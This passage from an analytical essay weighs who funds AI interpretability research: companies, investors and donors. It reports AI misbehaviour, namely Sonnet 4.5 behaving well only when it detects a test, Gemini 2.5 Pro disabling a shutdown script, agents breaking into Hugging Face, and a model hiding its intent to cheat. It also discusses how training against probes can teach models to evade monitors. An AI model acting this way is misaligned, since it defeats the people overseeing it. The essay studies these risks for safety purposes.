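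OpenAI later began using Goodfire's work without owning the company. In November it accepted Goodfire's researchers as one of its four outside assessors, an arrangement that thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI pays for it, this is stronger evidence of demand than any valuation, because OpenAI can see the results and stop paying if they aren't useful.

### Tools that stay outside the model

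Companies that want safer or more reliable AI can also buy it from firms that don't examine a model's activations, and these firms compete with interpretability firms for the same budgets.

| Company | Raised | Lead investor | Product | Evidence of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WitnessAI | $27.5M in May 2024, then $58M | Ballistic Ventures and Google Ventures, then Sound Ventures | Security and monitoring for companies' use of AI models and agents | Recurring revenue up more than 500% in a year, by its own account |
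| Scaled Cognition | $100M in June 2026 | Khosla Ventures | Its own language model, built for customer service | Genesys uses the model in its cloud platform |

LA Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M*, based on information from the company, describes a product that covers both companies' own models and models in the cloud. Such a tool has to work by monitoring inputs and outputs, since cloud providers don't normally share activations. WitnessAI can therefore sell to any company whose staff use chatbots, while Goodfire's main product needs a customer with a model whose internals it can access. WitnessAI's claimed growth of 500% multiplies revenue by six, but without a starting point, that could mean going from $200,000 to $1.2 million a year or from $5 million to $30 million. Still, it is a claim about revenue from customers, and Goodfire's funding announcements contain no such claim.

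WitnessAI has raised about $86 million across the two rounds in the table, well under half of Goodfire's total. So investors haven't avoided interpretability in favour of simpler tools. We can't tell from two companies which kind of tool attracts more money overall, because AI security has many more vendors.

Scaled Cognition (2026) sells reliability by a third route. Its founders, who include the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein, argue that the architecture of today's models causes hallucinations, so they built a different kind of model instead of inspecting the usual kind. They claim that it eliminates hallucinations, but this needs an outside test. The evidence of buyers is stronger, since Genesys, whose customer-service software more than 8,000 organisations use, has put the model into its product. But Genesys is also an investor in Scaled Cognition and gains when the company looks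 successful. PYMNTS's *Scaled Cognition Raises $100 Million to Address AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports a valuation of $750 million, which is 60% of Goodfire's, though Scaled Cognition had raised one fewer round.

Hallucination is the fault that customers notice most easily, and investors are still funding work on it. Resect AI, in Washougal, Washington, came out of stealth in September 2026 with $25 million to address it (Schlosser 2026, *Startup takes on AI hallucinations with $25M*). But Verascient, a startup in Cape Town, scrapped the hallucination detector it first built because its founders concluded that language models were improving and hallucinating less. Santam, a South African insurer, disagrees and regards hallucination as a foreseeable engineering risk (iAfrica, *Cape Town's Verascient Raises $1.2m to Give AI Agents Enterprise Memory*).

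Verascient is tiny, and its founders may be wrong about hallucinations. But its decision shows how demand for tools that fix visible faults could disappear. Better models have fewer such faults, so customers have less reason to pay to find them. If alignment is easy, this would do little harm, because the need for the tools would shrink too. If alignment is hard, ordinary training might remove the faults that customers can see and leave the hidden ones. Customers would then stop paying while the tools were still needed, and a donor who had counted on their money would have to replace it.

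## Why do the large AI companies pay for interpretability?

The companies that could pay Goodfire most, those that build the largest models, already employ their own interpretability researchers. They may fund this work because it improves their products, or because their leaders and staff fear that advanced AI will go wrong. It may also attract recruits and good publicity, or protect them against accidents and regulators. The reason affects how long the money will last. A company that wants better products will stop paying when a cheaper method does the same job, while a change of leaders may end funding that was motivated by fears about advanced AI.

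### Anthropic's first four years

Chris Olah began studying the internals of neural networks systematically at Google and continued at OpenAI. When he, Amodei and others left to found Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the new company and turned from image models to language models. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said the work had no commercial value for about the first four years. Anthropic kept a team on it despite fierce competition because it considered understanding these models a public good. It also published the results, which its competitors could use.

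This is good evidence of conviction, because a company that only wanted a better product would hardly pay for four years of research and then give it away. But Amodei had a reason to tell the story this way. Michael Froman, the Council's president, had just said that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of a mission as marketing, and had asked for counterexamples. Interpretability was the first one Amodei gave. By then the team was also helping Anthropic's reputation, whatever its founders had intended.

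That reputation has commercial value. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win business from big companies. Amodei has described some of the same work as a sacrifice, pointing out in a January 2026 essay that Anthropic's safety reports on new models often run to hundreds of pages and take effort that it could have spent pursuing commercial advantage. Both accounts may be right, since work that takes effort away from commercial goals can still win customers. Neither is specifically about interpretability, though, and most corporate buyers probably know that Anthropic claims to be careful without knowing what its interpretability researchers do.

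In an April 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, several years before he expected a full "MRI for AI". He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He mentioned only after that, with the words "if it helps", that Anthropic would seek a unique commercial advantage from interpretability, and he advised competitors who disliked this to invest more too. He seems to have meant this for companies that the safety argument hadn't persuaded. Someone who mainly wanted to profit from a lead would have no reason to urge his rivals to catch up.

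The commercial claim may still be sincere. Amodei says that the law blocks the use of opaque models in mortgage assessments, although lenders can mostly comply by using simpler models or cheaper explanations. He also lists more time for interpretability among the benefits of restricting chip exports to China, which would be a strange reason to give if he saw interpretability only as a product feature. But Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors in any case. The essay also advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and invites neuroscientists to switch fields.

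### A suspiciously good test score

Anthropic's use of its interpretability researchers is better evidence of why it pays for the work than its chief executive's statements are. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes how Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might misbehave, and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%.

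Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. So a team led by Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey steered the model by subtracting a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested, then ran the tests again. The model now misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering.

The 8% figure is not a clean measurement. DeepMind's team points out that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour the tests were looking for. They don't believe that happened, but they consider it important to check. They also regard current alignment tests as highly contrived.

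Conviction explains this audit better than product value does, because a company that cared only about sales could have published the 0% and moved on. But Anthropic also had its reputation to protect if Sonnet later misbehaved in public.

Lindsey's team had five people. If each cost Anthropic $1 million a year, the team would cost $5 million a year, an amount a founder of a large AI company can approve without a business case. That founder or a successor could end the funding just as easily.

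### What the companies publish

If product value or regulation were the main motive, all the leading companies should do similar amounts of interpretability research, because they sell similar products under similar laws. Their published papers are a rough way to check whether they do.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and kept papers that were on a company's site or had a first author affiliated with one of the companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers to its best-fitting category.

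| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Seven other topics | 11 | 14% |

Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues give the total at that point in the text as 17 instead of 19, perhaps because they didn't update it after correcting an error in their code. With either total, Anthropic wrote more than the other two companies combined.

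The data may undercount DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, a DeepMind interpretability researcher, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the report, that the dataset missed about half of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output. Even if all seven papers from outside Anthropic were DeepMind's and the true number was 14, Anthropic would still have written 12 of 26, or 46%.

So the motive was probably stronger at Anthropic than elsewhere, as the conviction explanation predicts. Delaney and colleagues also suggested that Anthropic's focus on interpretability may reflect its particular values and history. But they left values out of their formal analysis because it is hard to tell how values would decide between research topics, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow. They analysed reputation, regulation and usefulness instead.

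They expected progress in interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with most customers, who wouldn't notice it, at least in the near future. Skilled engineers would notice, which would help with hiring. They also thought that understanding models better would make it easier to design good ones, but only indirectly, since nobody could say which improvements would follow. Regulation could either encourage or discourage the work. A company that understands its models will find it easier to comply with a law that requires explanations. But governments may be more willing to pass such a law if interpretability improves, so a company that wants to avoid the law might prefer slower progress. Neither effect can have been large, since lawmakers have so far required little that depends on internal analysis.

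The paper does not list interpretability among the topics expected to stall without outside money. It warns that it can't be used on its own to identify promising grants, because it doesn't assess how likely each kind of research is to work.

Interpretability's 24% share of papers probably overstates its share of what the companies spend. Interpretability papers reveal little that helps attackers, as Delaney and colleagues note, while robustness papers may show them how to defeat a model's defences. Companies also have reason to keep work secret when it improves their products, so a count of papers leaves out much of the research that would support the commercial explanation.

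In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered a broader set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

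Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. Only 67 company papers, or 4%, dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and hallucinations, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. They blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with AI as a threat to humanity's existence. They complain that Anthropic announced interpretability work to find risks inside models without a matching investment in research on safeguards after release, even though it was documenting that criminals already used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware.

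This complaint counts against the view that companies buy interpretability for its product value. If they did, the research should concentrate on faults that users notice, but Strauss and colleagues object that it concentrates on speculative ones. Their evidence is limited, because they found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and a company that discovers how to reduce hallucinations may not publish the method. They report that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because it was holding papers back for competitive reasons. The companies may therefore be working privately on the faults that users notice.

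### Rockets and careers

In October 2024, a month after the IAPS report, a LessWrong post started an argument about the same question. It compared interpretability with the American space programme of the 1960s. Its author thinks NASA would have received far less money if rockets had had no military use, and that companies' commercial interest draws idealistic researchers into interpretability in a similar way.

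Several commenters thought the commercial case was weak. One knew of no major contribution to AI capabilities that would not have happened without interpretability. The post's author suggested two: Anthropic's steering vectors and Hyena, a proposed replacement for the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, which needs less computation. The commenter doubted that steering with sparse autoencoders was better than other ways of steering, and expected little of Hyena but had not looked at it closely. Another commenter suggested earning revenue by using interpretability to find the training data that most improves a model, but thought that the method would be expensive and that researchers could already guess which data would help. Goodfire's later work on preference data attempts something similar, although Goodfire mostly looked for harmful lessons in the data.

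A different objection was that interpretability affects how engineers think, even if nobody can trace a product to it. The commenter compared Olah's work to a good linear algebra textbook, which many of the best machine-learning researchers have read and must have benefited from somehow. This may be right, but it does little to explain why companies pay for interpretability, because a company also benefits from a textbook that somebody else paid for.

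Companies may fund interpretability for reasons other than direct profit. The commenter who doubted the capabilities benefits thought that until a research direction has produced clear results, whether a company backs it depends largely on chance, such as what appeals to research leaders and whether a good researcher who wants to do it is available. Interpretability does well on both counts. Its projects are well defined and give quick feedback, unlike much of alignment research. Leaders find it far more appealing than what the commenter called "weird philosophy", though far less appealing than training on human feedback. The post's author conceded that company leaders might favour interpretability because it resembles ordinary machine learning, without expecting to make money from it.

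Another commenter suspected that companies value interpretability mainly as training for engineers. Someone who has spent a year running experiments on activations can move to a well-paid job building models, and the companies know how to judge such work when hiring. On this view, Anthropic and Google DeepMind benefit from mentoring newcomers in interpretability because some will end up improving products. A sceptic doubted that anyone at DeepMind hires interpretability researchers for this reason, but found it plausible for Anthropic's junior posts. The sceptic also guessed that direct commercial benefit explains the funding of less than half of the company staff whose stated aim is to prevent an AI takeover, but declined to justify the guess beyond citing personal experience.

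The training explanation may account for why many young researchers choose interpretability, because it keeps other careers open, even if companies don't fund it for that reason. The supply of researchers would then stay healthy as long as the wider job market did, but could shrink if AI took over more of the ordinary engineering work.

Commenters criticized the rocket analogy, and their criticism fits interpretability funding better than the analogy does. One said that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets rather than the other way round. Another thought the programme's main purpose was prestige, to convince neutral countries that the American system was superior. If companies fund interpretability partly for prestige too, the money depends on their audience staying impressed.

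Google and Anthropic published their results on probes after the debate. Those results strengthen the case for direct product value, but only for one inexpensive tool, and they don't explain why Anthropic had already spent years on interpretability.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his hopes by July, when podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him. The interview's summary suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other techniques, should help developers get by. The team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

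Researchers who take this approach start with a "North Star", a problem that must be solved for advanced AI to go well, such as catching a model that is secretly scheming. They then choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show progress on that problem. One example is Anthropic's auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a planted objective. The researchers try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting, and drop an idea if they see no good signal within about two weeks.

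The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active components. They could improve that score without knowing what the improvement was good for. They learned much more by testing whether autoencoders made better probes, and found that the autoencoders mostly didn't.

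One of their examples did not require the more expensive methods of analysing a model's internals. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems, a message warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like resistance to human control, a classic worry in AI safety. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

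The team itself raises the suspicion that Google wanted something useful for its money, and denies it, saying that it has a lot of autonomy and believes this is the best approach for preparing for advanced AI. It also distinguishes its work, which uses proxy tasks only to test whether a method works, from "applied interpretability", where the objective is the real task, such as monitoring for misuse today. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk summarising the change, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 as an example, which is a safety problem and not a Google product.

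The researchers' denial is a credible account of what they think, but it doesn't rule out commercial influence. Several of them built the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. A safety researcher who wants results on current models within weeks will often choose the same projects as a product manager, so the choice of projects doesn't show which motive is behind it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the pragmatic agenda as a way to quickly develop monitoring and control tools such as probes and steering vectors. A company could also put these tools into a product.

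One commenter under the post objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. The team thinks this might be true and admits that its members disagree about it, but argues that curiosity-driven work attracts too many researchers because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the agenda is coherent but argues that a method can be useful without providing understanding. It gives the example of tools that explain activations in words. Such a tool might report that a model was reasoning about being tested when the activations contained nothing of the kind, and a researcher who scored the tool only on its results could miss the error.

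### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI relied more on what its models write. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said its main interpretability strategy was to keep a model's written reasoning faithful. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If training never rewards or penalises those steps, it doesn't push the model to make them look good, and a monitor that reads them can detect what the model is really doing. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile". OpenAI shows ChatGPT's users only a summary of the reasoning, because their reactions to the full text could shape it. Some OpenAI researchers also studied activations, including the group that found the toxic persona component, but the company's main strategy didn't depend on that work.

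After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added probes to its monitoring, discussed buying Goodfire and accepted the startup's researchers as outside assessors. This visible failure seems to have raised OpenAI's demand for analysis of model internals.

Internal analysis was only part of the response, since OpenAI reportedly also wanted to buy a conventional security firm. The motives are also hard to separate, because California's lawsuit and the White House accord meant that fear of accidents and fear of governments pushed in the same direction. Altman had also taken an interest in Cammarata's audits of neurons, so OpenAI might have spent more on interpretability even without these events.

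The incident shows that OpenAI will pay for internal analysis when a failure is public and expensive. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would pay if alignment were hard, because visible failures and hard alignment don't always occur together. If alignment is easy, agents can still break out of a badly built test environment. The developer can then fix the environment, retrain the agents and watch them more closely. Those ordinary methods would be enough, but the developer might also pay for a good deal of interpretability work out of alarm or because a court wants answers. If alignment is hard, the worst failures may leave no sign in a model's outputs until the model is very capable, and a company that waits for signs would have no reason to spend more before then.

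If alignment is hard, models could also fail visibly and often, and companies would then spend heavily without help from donors. But visible failures can disappear because the tests have stopped working, as happened in Anthropic's first tests of Sonnet 4.5. A company that set its interpretability budget by the failures it could see would have had a reason to cut that budget at that point.

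## Which interpretability research would companies leave undone, and who funds it now?

A company that sets its interpretability budget by the failures it can see will leave some useful research undone, and economic theory suggests that this is likely to be basic research. Richard Nelson observed in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that basic research often helps other people more than the firm that paid for it. The firm counts only the benefit it can keep, so it does less of this research than would be best for everyone. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge what an idea is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it.

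Suppose a project costs *C*, is worth *B* to the world, and lets the firm keep a share *s* of that value. The firm will fund it if

*sB* > *C*

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and produces $30 million in benefits. A firm that can keep half of the benefits gets $15 million and goes ahead, and everyone else gets the other $15 million. A firm that can keep only a fifth would get $6 million, so it declines, although the project would have left the world $20 million better off. So firms neglect research with wide benefits only when their own share is worth less than the cost.

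Nelson also expected firms with many kinds of products to do more basic research, because they are more likely to find a use for a surprising result. Google fits that description well, which is a reason to check whether companies are already doing a line of research before deciding that the research needs donors.

### Assurance against hidden aims

A customer who tries two chatbots can't tell which one has hidden aims because both behave well in the trial, so she has no reason to pay more for the one whose developer checked. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't customers.

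A developer's own potential losses in a catastrophe don't give it enough reason to fund all the research that would be worthwhile for the world. Suppose $100 million of research would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 billion to the world. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than its own value, so the reduction is worth only $50 million to its shareholders, and they would turn the project down.

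Companies do some of this research anyway. Anthropic paid for the audit that found Sonnet 4.5 behaving worse when it didn't detect that it was being tested, and OpenAI added probes to its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. The audit took a team of five. It shows that a worried company will pay that much for assurance, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would pay twenty times as much.

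There is also some doubt about whether interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda's May 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues against the view, found in Amodei's essay and elsewhere, that it is the route to them. To declare a model honest, a researcher has to show that deception is absent, but present methods leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and the researcher can't be sure that part is harmless. Nanda doesn't think testing outputs works better, because a model capable enough to deceive its developers could also behave well under test. He concludes that no current line of research is likely to give highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, and that interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

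Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect "most" model problems. That is a lower bar than the near-certainty Nanda thinks is out of reach, so the two disagree less than the title suggests. An unreliable check can still be useful. If output tests miss 20% of deceptive models, and an internal check misses half of those that remain, the developer misses 10% instead of 20%. This only works if the two methods fail on different models. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is encouraging because the internal method worked where the ordinary tests had stopped working. AuditBench is less encouraging because neither kind of tool did much better than plain chat on the models that concealed best.

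Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 article that large networks are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow. They would rather study the overall patterns in a model's activity. The Federation of American Scientists memo, which supports interpretability, acknowledges their article. A company that agreed with Hendrycks and Hiscott would stop paying for reverse-engineering but might go on paying for probes.

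Nanda's view, if right, weakens the commercial case for assurance more than the philanthropic case. A company could charge for a certificate that a model has no hidden aims, but it would struggle to sell a check that only halves an unknown risk. A donor who cares about the total risk can still value that reduction.

### Long-range theory

Some researchers study why neural networks organise themselves as they do, without expecting the answer to be useful soon. Timaeus, a nonprofit, uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how structure forms inside a model during training. The most likely customers for such work are other researchers, who can read it for free. Google DeepMind's interpretability team drops an idea after about two weeks without promising results, so it is unlikely to do much of this research.

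Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire is the best counterexample to the idea that companies will leave basic interpretability research undone. In an October 2026 essay, he argued that neural networks look opaque mostly because researchers have had bad tools and too little imagination. Hindustan Times describes his example, a neuron in an image model that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as proof that a model packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

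He then studied GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. Using modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. If his judgements about individual neurons are right, the figure for the whole model is within about four percentage points of that. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. But the two percentages measure different things, because in 2023 the researchers scored how well an explanation written by GPT-4 predicted each neuron's activity. A neuron can have one main meaning that an automated explanation fails to capture, so part of the rise comes from the change in measure.

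Nanda objects that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody can check them one at a time. Being able to read 70% of neurons is also far from an assurance. If a behaviour depended on ten neurons picked at random, the chance that all ten were readable would be roughly 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. At 99% readable, it would be about 90%. Frontier models have millions of neurons, and it is too early to tell whether Cammarata's approach will work on them.

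Even with those doubts, this is basic research, and Goodfire, a company backed by venture capital, paid for it for commercial reasons. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out a plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, and says that progress depends on how well researchers can interpret models. He lists several unsolved problems. The meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so a tool that worked at the start may be out of date by the end. Concepts may lie along curved surfaces in the activations, whereas current tools mostly look for straight lines. Researchers have also paid little attention to interpreting gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. A firm that needs those answers for its product will pay for the research even if its competitors can read the results.

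The essay also credits methods that Goodfire took from elsewhere, including preventative steering, which came from Anthropic's persona vectors, and patterning, which came from researchers at Timaeus. Goodfire used its early funding to develop SPD, a method for finding a model's components. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq had worked on its predecessor at Apollo Research, then a grant-funded nonprofit, and continued at Goodfire. In these cases donors paid for the early stage and investors for a later one. That makes it hard to say what companies would have funded on their own, because without the early work the ideas might not have existed.

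### Open tools and datasets

Anyone can copy an open tool, a public dataset or published model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training), so their makers can't charge for them. Goodfire's study of preference data depended on such public goods. The company used the fully open post-training stack of the nonprofit Ai2 and benefited from a published demonstration of its own product.

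Companies give away more than the theory predicts. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Few university groups could have afforded to train these autoencoders. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer, and a version that runs on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up the components of open models. Releasing such tools costs a company little once it has built them for its own use. It also attracts recruits, and outsiders may find improvements.

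But these gifts mostly concern small open models, because a company that published the internals of its best model would help competitors copy it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4o. Companies also have little reason to maintain a tool once the people who built it have moved on and their own staff no longer use it. Neuronpedia and university groups do much of this work with grant funding.

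### Independent inspection

The public would like to know whether a developer's claims about its own models are true, but it can't buy that knowledge. Only the developer can give an inspector access to the models, and a developer that does so would prefer a favourable report.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has done most of the inspections so far. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then published a joint report after the developers approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals.

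The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was more intrusive. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI over several visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. So the inspectors lacked both time and good tools for the analysis.

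In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. OpenAI announced the first four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

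| Assessor | What it examines | Who the findings are for |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The public, for released models only; the full version goes to a board committee |
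| Goodfire | Training runs, which it monitors and debugs | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. OpenAI's researchers are to use the findings to make improvements, and Goodfire will publish some lessons as the work proceeds. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on model internals and whose findings are mainly for the company's own staff. It also has a product to sell to OpenAI. If Goodfire helps to repair a fault it finds, it will partly be judging its own work in any later assessment.

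The other assessors have more formal duties to the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but, according to the terms thezvi quotes, can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently.

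*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI. OpenAI must approve each staff member in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace.

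Critics say that this falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they point out what an inspector has missed. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

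Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the announcement a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. All three know how OpenAI handles inspectors, though they may hold a grudge. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate and can set different terms for each of them. It also finds Goodfire's assessment the most vaguely described, since Goodfire says only that it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

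OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. In its reply, OpenAI didn't address the lack of access to Slack. Still, the terms let assessors say publicly where OpenAI limited them, so outsiders will be able to see some of what the critics are worried about.

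The pilot partly contradicts the claim that nobody will arrange independent inspection. OpenAI gave access, but Transluce has to raise the money for salaries elsewhere. The sums are small. If each of Apollo's six people costs $300,000 a year, their four months of work cost $600,000. More money would pay for more inspectors, but it wouldn't give them access to Slack.

### Can a company train on the signals it uses as a check?

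Most of these gaps exist because nobody pays for the work. A 2026 dispute about Goodfire raised another possibility, that paying customers could damage a method others need for assurance. McGrath compares ordinary training to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, because developers train a model, test it afterwards, and guess how to adjust the next run. Under his plan, which he calls "intentional design", developers would see what each training example is about to teach and choose what the model learns.

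In his example, a model trains on a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. It gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, in which each component *j* has a direction *d*ⱼ in the activations. At each token *t* of the text, the gradient *g*ₜ describes how the activations would have to change to improve the training score. The effect of the text on component *j* is then

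mean over *t* of *f*ⱼ(*t*) × (*d*ⱼ · *g*ₜ)

where *f*ⱼ(*t*) is how active the component is at that token. The result is a list of components, with labels such as "pirate speech", showing how strongly the text acts on each. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same habit. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this, and summarises the principle behind them as not fighting backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients.

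Critics fear that a model trained on internal signals will learn to make the signals look good. The Cognitive Revolution traces the worry to an OpenAI experiment on reasoning models. When the researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. In 2025 thezvi called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". A developer who uses a probe only for testing can detect a bad model with it. If she trains against the probe, the model may lose the fault, or it may keep the fault in a form the probe no longer detects.

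Suppose 10 of every 100 training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and a probe catches 8 of those 10 models with no false alarms.

- A developer who uses the probe only as a test scraps the 8. Of the 92 models that pass, 2 are faulty, or about 2%.
- A developer who trains the 8 until the probe goes quiet gets 100 models that pass. If the training repaired half of them and taught the other half to hide, 6 are faulty, or 6%.

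She may still prefer the second policy, since it saves eight expensive training runs and each pass looks as good as before.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions of the method fail this way. In response, McGrath cites the company's work on hallucinations, where the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training couldn't change the activations they read. He says this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. He also proposes using some interpretability techniques for training and different ones for testing.

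In the calculation above, adding a second method that also catches 80% of faults would leave about 1% of the passing models faulty, if it caught the evasive models as often as the others. If the models that learned to fool the probe also fooled the second method, about 4% would still be faulty. So the benefit of the second method depends heavily on whether the two sets of techniques are independent. Two probes trained on the same activations probably aren't. A probe and a method that examines weights might be, but nobody has shown this for a model that has a reason to hide something. The hallucination result doesn't settle the question, because a model can invent a fact without concealing an aim.

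Goodfire's founders told The Cognitive Revolution that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research, and said that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today. They argue that AI is advancing so fast that researchers should explore every path to controlling it. Goodfire could do its task at OpenAI without training on internal signals, although a brief to "improve alignment" doesn't exclude such training.

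The harm that critics fear is also a spillover. A company that trains a model on an interpretability signal gets a better product now, but everyone is worse off if the signal later stops working as a check. Researchers could reduce this harm by developing methods that nobody uses in training, and by testing them on models that others have trained to evade detection. A startup would find such methods hard to sell, because they lose their value as checks once a company uses them to improve its products.

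### Who pays for the gaps

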